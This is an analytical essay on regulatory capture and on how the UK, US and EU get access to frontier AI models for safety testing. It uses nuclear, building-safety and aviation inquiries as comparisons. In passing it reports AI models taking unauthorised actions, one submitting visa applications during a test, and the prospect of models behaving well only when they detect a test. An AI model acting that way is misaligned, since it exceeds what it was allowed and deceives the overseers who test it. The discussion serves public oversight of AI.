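Before the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had the legal authority to inspect nuclear plants. But it belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Its staff often knew less about reactors than the engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, and few had time to catch up because, like other Japanese civil servants, they changed posts every few years.

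Japan's parliament set up an independent commission to investigate the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in 2012. It found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not taken adequate precautions, but did not specifically instruct it to take them. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, well above the reactors' ground level, but it did not tell NISA until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

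In the early 1990s, a second public body, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It asked the operators to write the explanation of why this was unnecessary. This resembles Agrell and Gautier's model, in which a regulator passes on the firm's study instead of doing its own, except that the Japanese regulator asked for a particular conclusion.

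The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It concluded that the normal relationship between regulator and firm had reversed, because the operators had better information and used it to delay or weaken new rules. Extra powers would not have helped NISA much if it was reluctant to use the ones it had. More expertise might have helped, but an expert inside a ministry that wanted the reactors to run might still have found it hard to speak up.

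In September 2012, Japan replaced both bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry, and restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Within months, a senior official at the new authority gave Japan Atomic Power, which operates the Tsuruga plant, a draft assessment of possible active faults beneath a reactor before it was published. He lost his post as a result. But in 2024, the authority refused to let that reactor restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault, the first time it had rejected a restart under the post-Fukushima rules.

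That decision is some evidence that the reform worked, but the public had also become much more afraid of nuclear accidents by then, which might have made even the old regulator tougher.

### A testing laboratory and its customers

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017. The flames spread quickly mainly because the cladding panels had cores of flammable plastic. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, discussed at length the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which tested building materials and advised the government on fire safety. BRE was part of government until it was privatised in 1997. Manufacturers then paid it to test their products, and ministers continued to use its expertise.

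BRE knew about the danger years before the fire because cladding with the same type of plastic core had burned violently in a test it ran for the government in 2001. The government didn't publish the result or tighten its guidance in response. The inquiry mainly blamed the government department for this, and also found that officials had restricted the scope of BRE's work on fires and sometimes ended investigations before BRE could reach proper conclusions. BRE therefore faced pressure from the government as well as from the companies whose products it tested.

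In 2014, the Building Research Establishment (BRE) tested a wall that included insulation made by Celotex. The wall also contained fire-resistant boards, added at critical points to help it pass, but BRE's report didn't mention them. Celotex then marketed the insulation for tall buildings, and builders used it on Grenfell Tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit in the way Celotex arranged the test. Senior BRE staff had also advised manufacturers on how to meet the criteria by which BRE would judge them. The inquiry criticised BRE's lack of scientific rigour and found that it had sometimes put the interests of existing customers and its own standing in the industry ahead of public safety.

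Manufacturers supplied the samples and chose which tests to buy, so BRE could examine only what they brought in. It could still have described those samples accurately. Readers of a report that a wall had passed needed to know exactly what the wall contained, just as readers of an AI safety test need to know which model version the testers used and whether its safeguards were on.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. In February 2025, the government accepted a single regulator but didn't want it to certify products, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. Both positions are reasonable, because a regulator that certified products wouldn't need to please manufacturers but might be slow to admit that a product it had certified was dangerous.

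### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors full-time at nuclear plants. It began doing this in the late 1970s and extended the practice to every operating site after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Most sites now have at least two inspectors.

Federal rules require the operator to give these resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access to the plant that its regular employees have, so they don't depend on the plant's goodwill to get in. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC pays the inspectors, restricts their investments in the industry, and normally moves them after at most seven years at one site. Inspectors from regional offices also visit, so the residents aren't the only people judging the plant.

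The NRC's seven-year tenure limit is long compared with the two or three visits after which the inspection records of medical device plants showed a decline. The agency appears to value knowledge of a particular reactor enough to accept some risk of familiarity. But no one has compared different tenure limits at similar reactors, so there is little evidence that seven years is better than four or ten.

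Having inspectors on site did not prevent a serious safety failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Plant staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid two years earlier. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. The NRC's inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information, partly because the agency considered the plant well run.

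In autumn 2001, NRC managers suspected that plants like Davis-Besse had cracks around openings in the lid, and staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. After the operator objected, managers let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to reduce the operator's costs had strongly influenced the decision, though the NRC's chairman disagreed. Rotating the inspectors at the plant couldn't have prevented this, because the decision came from headquarters.

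### Confidential reports to NASA

Southwest Airlines reported its violations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish it, and one FAA inspector decided whether to accept the reports. The older Aviation Safety Reporting System avoids this by sending pilots' reports to NASA, which cannot punish them.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their instructions for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, took over collecting the reports, and the programme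 became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Suppose a pilot descends too early, nearly hits another aircraft, and sends NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot to clarify the details. They then remove anything that would identify the pilot and add the account to a public database. If the FAA finds out about the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it normally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it to avoid a penalty.

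The system has received more than two million reports. It gives individuals a reason to report problems, whereas the programme Southwest used protected the company. A mechanic or pilot can report something that managers would rather keep quiet, and the people who receive the report have no relationship with the airline to protect.

The system gets candid reports, but it has less certainty about them and less power to act on them. NASA doesn't verify most of what it receives, and it warns users that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. The FAA can't easily investigate a report when it doesn't know which crew was involved, and NASA can pass on warnings but has no authority to ground aircraft. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, a captain complained to NASA that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost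 criminally insufficient". The complaint was in the public database when a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

### What inquiries can't show

Almost all of these inquiries began after a disaster or a scandal. This makes it easy to blame any trait the failed monitors shared, even if successful monitors had it too. Suppose 90 out of 100 inspection offices are on friendly terms with the firms they oversee, and that friendliness has no effect on safety. If two offices fail, there is about an 81 per cent chance that both will be friendly. An inquiry into only those two would probably link friendliness to failure.

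The inspector general's Southwest investigation also looked at Northwest Airlines, where the FAA had moved another inspector to office duties after he raised safety concerns and the airline complained about him. This second case makes it less likely that one bad supervisor was the whole problem, but whistleblowers had drawn attention to both cases. Examining a few offices at random would have been more informative, including some where inspectors and airlines got on well and the airline fixed the problems it disclosed.

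Hindsight also makes warnings easier to recognise. After Fukushima, the tsunami estimates stood out among everything NISA might have worried about. The commission could still fairly criticise NISA for doing so little about a danger the agency had identified five years earlier. But the commission couldn't know how many similar warnings had not been followed by an accident, and an agency that acted on every such warning would close many safe plants.

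Days after the Southwest hearings in April 2008, new FAA audits found that American Airlines hadn't fully complied with a safety order on its MD-80 aircraft. American grounded more than 300 of them and cancelled 3,100 flights, disrupting more than 250,000 passengers. Critics who had just heard that the FAA was too friendly with airlines now complained that it was too harsh. The groundings may have been unnecessary. Inquiries are much less likely to follow a cautious decision than a crash, so there are few detailed published studies of monitors who were too strict.

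## Voluntary access in Britain and the United States

Most of the regulators in those inquiries had legal powers they were slow to use. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department have no legal power to order a developer to hand over a model. In 2026, the British institute missed an important new model, while the American centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings. Some of these problems look like capture, but governments appear to have caused more of them than developers did.

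### What UK AISI sees and publishes

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it relies on developers' goodwill for early access and that changing this would take legislation. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A body that tests models before release doesn't fit easily into that approach.

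Companies have still given the institute considerable access voluntarily. In May 2026, a minister told Parliament that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. "Engaged" could mean anything from a phone call to weeks of testing, but the public record is more specific about several models.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
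|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Anthropic | April | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Announced 30 September | Under test by 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Mid-November | Yes |

Developers sometimes give the institute more access than customers get. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute tested both Astra models with their safeguards disabled.

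The institute publishes some of its results quickly. In April, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers used the institute's tests to warn companies that the model was substantially better at cyberattacks than earlier ones (UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026)). On 1 December, the institute reported that the two Astra models had broken into a simulated company network it had spent five months building. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute also plans to run the test on other companies' models.

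The December report listed many caveats, including that the institute had set up its own network incorrectly, which made the models' task easier than intended. The institute might have left this out if it had wanted only to impress ministers.

But the public got this report about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister had seen the findings before publication, and that OpenAI pointed out it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the version the institute tested. Customers deciding whether to use the model on its first day couldn't have read the report, though there can be good reasons for a delay, such as giving people time to fix weaknesses.

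The report is also only modest evidence that the institute will publish findings a developer dislikes. A finding that OpenAI's model is exceptionally good at hacking is alarming, but it is also good publicity for the model. A harder test of the institute's independence would be publishing that the safeguards on a product already on sale were easy to get around.

The institute never publishes the details of some of its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, write that the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. If developers fixed them, the public benefited without hearing about it, but outsiders can't check how many they fixed.

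The AI Security Institute can also do some research without anybody's permission, because developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download and test. Its website describes a comparison in which two recent open models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Open models therefore make access to American developers less valuable. If every American developer denied the institute access, it could still study roughly comparable hacking abilities in open Chinese models about half a year later. But that would be late for a warning, and the institute would learn little from an open Chinese model about Anthropic's safeguards or how Anthropic's agents behave.

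### The British government's other interests

The British government wants investment and help with public services from developers, as well as models to test. In February 2025, on the day it gave the institute its present name, it announced a memorandum with Anthropic about using AI in public services and supporting growth. That July it signed another with OpenAI, which covered infrastructure investment, wider use of AI and sharing technical information with the institute. It formed a partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and the institute signed a new research memorandum with the company.

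None of these agreements is evidence that ministers have softened a safety finding, but they give a developer more than one way to respond to an unwelcome report. For example, OpenAI could bring up the report in talks about a data centre instead of refusing the institute access to its next model.

UK AISI's place in government makes capture more of a concern. According to its website, it is a directorate of the science department. By September 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, held posts in both the Cabinet Office and a department for business, innovation, science and trade. Japan's nuclear regulator similarly belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The comparison is limited because UK AISI can't delay or block a product, so a developer has less to gain from pressuring it.

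Government departments are customers too. In October, Narayan said that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A state that relies on these models to defend its systems has good reason to want them tested well, but also to stay on friendly terms with the suppliers.

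Some people who built British AI policy have since joined developers. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that advises former ministers on new jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that his government had introduced policies that people could see as benefiting such a company. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan about possible conflicts of interest over a senior role at Anthropic for Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September, when a second committee wrote to ministers about the matter.

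These cases involve people who shaped policy rather than tested models. Evaluators leaving for companies whose models they had just assessed would be a closer parallel to the patent examiners who favoured future employers. Anthropic's connections also didn't stop it from withholding a model from the institute Sunak had created.

### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with it in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name, as Britain has also done with its testing body. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

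By May 2026, the centre had signed or renegotiated agreements with five developers and claimed to have completed more than 40 evaluations. That count doesn't show how long the testers had with each model or whether the developer changed anything afterwards. The number of checks can also be a poor guide to their effect, since Gujarat's regulator doubled its inspections of some factories and hardly improved their compliance.

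CAISI's lack of money is a more obvious weakness. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. An agency with that budget has to choose which models and dangers to study, and it will be tempted to use tests that a developer has already prepared.

CAISI has one advantage over UK AISI in that the US government can badly hurt an American developer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia could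 obtain the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Amazon and other companies had also warned that people could get around the models' safeguards.

Anthropic shut both models down. Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department later lifted the controls. ITPro reported that, to get them lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to its models.

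After that, it is difficult to call Anthropic's cooperation with American testers entirely voluntary. The episode supports the argument by Coglianese and colleagues that companies talk to agencies that can make their lives harder. But a cabinet secretary, not CAISI's testers, controlled the threat and could use it for reasons other than safety. In July an official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

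A South Korean official told MLex in July that American influence over the release of models such as Mythos had made national AI safety institutes uneasy.

### From Mythos 5.1 to the October reversal

In August, UK AISI published a report on actions that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken without authorisation. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without first giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Similar American organisations received access.

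The news became public about a week later. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, only the week before. Some people in Britain feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI (Ruberry 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

Parliament, in turn, had trouble getting access to the institute. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone almost two months without confirmation. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026).

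De Zoete addressed the missing model in a letter to Byrne that the institute published later that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute was in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test major developers' models. In these passages, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he neither criticised Anthropic nor said whether the institute had asked for the model. Outsiders can't tell whether this was ordinary official caution or a director avoiding offence to a company he needs.

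On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted American systems to be secure before partners received them, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

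The White House had dropped its request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the British before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles.

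Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days between the loss of access and its return measures the gap between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 had launched 40 days before the Telegraph's story, and Narayan didn't name every model under test, so it is unclear from his announcement whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything else, as The Indian Express noted. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 22 September, and the public record doesn't show whether the institute had seen them.

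Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, one must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg. People have guessed that the company was retaliating for the August report, obeying American policy, worried about security, or making a business decision to avoid trouble.

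The timing supports **retaliation** as a possible explanation. Within weeks of the institute publishing an awkward report, one of the companies in it withheld a model for the first time. If the report was the reason, this would be a clear case of a firm punishing a monitor.

But the report also covered OpenAI, which let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. That doesn't rule out retaliation by Anthropic, since Anthropic might have taken offence when OpenAI didn't. If de Zoete's account is right, however, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, which would be a much broader step than it needed to punish one testing team in London. Nobody has published direct evidence of retaliation, such as an internal message or a complaint from the institute.

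American policy explains more. When Anthropic announced the model's launch, it limited access to US organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners. The official who spoke to Politico said US policy was to review every new frontier model. The British regained access to new models after the White House reversed its position.

The dates are harder to reconcile. Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before the press reported the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. If so, the order came before the first press reports of it. It is also odd that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week. American testers may have already finished with Astra but not with Mythos 5.1. In that case, a rule about who tests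 first would have delayed testing of Mythos 5.1 past its release date without delaying testing of Astra.

The administration cited security as its reason in both June and September. Mythos 5.1 was built for approved partners and had weaker safeguards than an ordinary product, so it made sense to limit who held it. This would justify checking how the British protected the model, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a government institute that had already handled the earlier Mythos and Fable models before release. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model away from one British team removes only a small part of the risk of theft.

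Commercial caution would look much like obedience to policy from the outside. In June, Anthropic had lost the use of its two best models for about two weeks because the Commerce Department objected to foreign access. A company with that experience might keep its next model in the United States without being told to. OpenAI had no such experience, which might explain why it behaved differently. British officials suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, but OpenAI's cooperation that same week counts against that.

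American policy and Anthropic's caution after June together probably explain most of what happened. The only evidence for retaliation is the timing. A dated copy of the White House request would help establish whether Anthropic followed instructions or anticipated them.

The lack of an explanation could itself do damage. The institute's staff could see that they had published a report on Anthropic's model and then did not get the next model. If some of them believed the two were connected, they might write their next report more gently, even if Anthropic had never thought about the August report. Developers that withhold a model for innocent reasons therefore have an interest in telling the testers why.

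One could also argue that the episode should make testers bolder, because they gain less by keeping a developer happy if a decision in Washington might end their access anyway. In the earlier numerical example, a testing body stayed silent about a finding worth 10 units because publishing would lose it access worth 12 units on average. Suppose that access also has a 20 per cent chance each round of ending for political reasons, whatever the body publishes. Each future round is then worth 0.64 of the one before instead of 0.8, and all future access is worth 2.56/0.36, or about 7 units, instead of 16. At the same 75 per cent risk of retaliation, publishing would lose the body about 5 units on average, which is less than the finding is worth, so the body publishes.

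### The White House and CAISSI

CAISI's problems began before the British ones. In April, it hired a director who was removed within days. Reports at the time connected his removal with his ties to Anthropic. Concern about capture would be a good reason to hesitate over a director with close links to a developer. But the administration and Anthropic were in open conflict by June, so officials may have objected more to Anthropic itself than to the conflict of interest.

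His successor resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of its parent institute fills in. By August, the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

During the same period, the White House was becoming more involved. In about April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information.

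Cairncross's office later asked developers to let American testers go before British ones, an understandable request given that Cairncross was helping to run the American testers. But by then the American centre had stopped publishing, while the British institute had not. If the request had stayed in force, the public could have waited longer for any government findings on a new model, even if both teams did excellent work.

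On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, so the officials who now coordinate safety policy must also promote the industry.

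The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", and one of the leaders is building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first incident on the force's agenda involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

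A reporting system could give the government much information that testing doesn't, since the most worrying events may happen inside a company long before release. Without a legal duty to report, however, the government would hear mainly from companies that chose to be candid or expected someone else to reveal the incident. Southwest Airlines also reported its own missed inspections, and the problem was how the FAA responded. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety standards.

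Reuters relayed on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who declined to be named.

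The move could help the centre, which has $10 million and no permanent director and may need powerful supporters. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. Decision-makers might also act sooner on findings that testers send them directly than on findings from a distant part of the Commerce Department.

Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes that harder to detect. Congress can ask for a written order from a minister or agency head to make a change, but there may be no record to request if a White House official mentions over the phone that a draft seems too alarming.

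The Super Intelligence Force met six developers and suppliers on 3 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed that by the end of the year they would form internal teams and hire the outside auditors they had promised in September's White House Accord. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. None of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* involves giving CAISSI a model or having it publish anything.

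### Capture or political control

Under the strict test, a monitor is captured only if the firm causes a lasting shift in the monitor's conduct. In the case of UK AISI, Anthropic's conduct visibly changed, but the public record doesn't show a shift in the institute's. The institute went on testing OpenAI's models and in December published a detailed and alarming account of what they could do, though it may have softened passages that no outsider has seen.

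CAISI clearly changed its conduct when it stopped publishing. Some results could help attackers, so keeping those private might serve the public. A complete halt is harder to defend, because earlier reports had evidently been safe enough to release and a centre can usually publish its general conclusions without the details.

No public evidence shows that a developer asked for the halt, and OpenAI wanted the centre to have more resources. OpenAI may have wanted this partly because a stronger federal tester could make other regulation seem less necessary, but a company that wanted a weak monitor would be unlikely to ask for a better-funded one. The centre appears to have lost much of its independence to the White House.

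Companies could still have influenced the centre through the White House. The administration says that companies should largely police themselves, and they have ample opportunity to encourage this view. If executives had complained to the president's staff about CAISI's reports, and the staff had then stopped the reports, the firms would have captured the centre without speaking to its testers. Showing this would require records of those conversations.

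The reports that CAISI didn't publish would also be useful evidence. If most of them criticized developers, the halt protected the industry, whether or not anyone intended it to. If they were routine, the loss of two directors and a shortage of staff might be enough to explain the halt. Congress could ask for a list of completed evaluations that shows when each was ready and which official decided not to release it.

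## Access backed by law in the European Union and American states

The European Union has powers over AI developers that UK AISI and its American counterpart lack. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents about an AI model, test the model and have it taken off the market. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, has so far relied mostly on conversation and written questions. No public record shows that it has forced a developer to hand over a model.

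### From conversation to compulsion

These powers apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots. The strictest duties apply to the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers have had to tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and to assess and reduce its risks. But the Commission couldn't enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when all the powers in the table below became usable, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

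| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess whether the developer is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information was insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request safety measures, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | It considers this necessary and appropriate |
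| 101 | Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access or safety measures. Because the dialogue is optional, a developer can't block a formal request by prolonging the talks.

Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that hands over ten studies and withholds an eleventh could be fined for an incomplete answer if the request covered all of them, but the Commission would first have to find out that the eleventh existed.

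If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, without having to show that earlier answers fell short.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules for these evaluations, came into force on 10 August 2026. It allows the European Commission to ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. For example, if the Office suspected that a model behaved well only when it detected a test, testers with only a customer's access would see just the model's answers. Under the regulation, they could also demand its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and inspect or change its internal state while it runs.

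The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. Restaurants in Florida seem to have learned what their usual inspector looked for, and a developer that can read the testers' questions could learn much faster what the testers look for.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they have owners, managers, staff or resources in common with a developer, and whether they had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether they have evaluated models for the Commission before. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. This flexibility is probably necessary because the field is so small. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

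Under Article 93, the Commission can request safety measures if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If the developer offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could fix a problem faster than litigation, but it gives the developer a chance to negotiate a weak remedy in private.

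The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the AI Act lists refusing access to a model as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The Commission must let the developer respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

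The European Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can also prompt the Office to act. Under Article 90, they can send the Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or at least 31 votes if the panel is full. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs from a developer.

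An alert makes it harder for the Office to ignore a danger quietly, because officials would have to explain why they did nothing about a written warning from dozens of scientists. But the Office is still free to do nothing, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

### Drafting the Code and the year of dialogue

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers a more detailed way to comply. Independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025 with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Most leading developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

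In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had been given privileged access to the drafting of the Code. Developers attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while civil-society groups were mostly limited to large online meetings and written comments. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance. It justified them by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to developers, and promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

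The Commission's reason is sensible, because a drafter who has never spoken to a developer might ask for tests that nobody can run. But it doesn't explain why critics couldn't attend the same workshops and challenge what the developers said. To show capture in the strict sense, the campaign groups would also need evidence that the workshops moved the text away from the public interest. Comparing successive drafts with the minutes would be a good start.

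In the year before its powers began, the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Mätzler calls its approach then "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents developers, so he saw this approach first-hand, but from their side.

In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, even the summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

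Access to models also depended on the company. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos produced no access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. He said an offer like OpenAI's would also be the "ideal outcome" of the talks with Anthropic. The Commission could not enforce its law at that point, so its position was much like UK AISI's, except that UK AISI had already tested Mythos.

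### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but the press had reported them by 26 August.

In some of the requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. Other requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission also wanted to know how much access developers gave to outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. The answers could show the Office where a developer had ignored an outside evaluator's concern.

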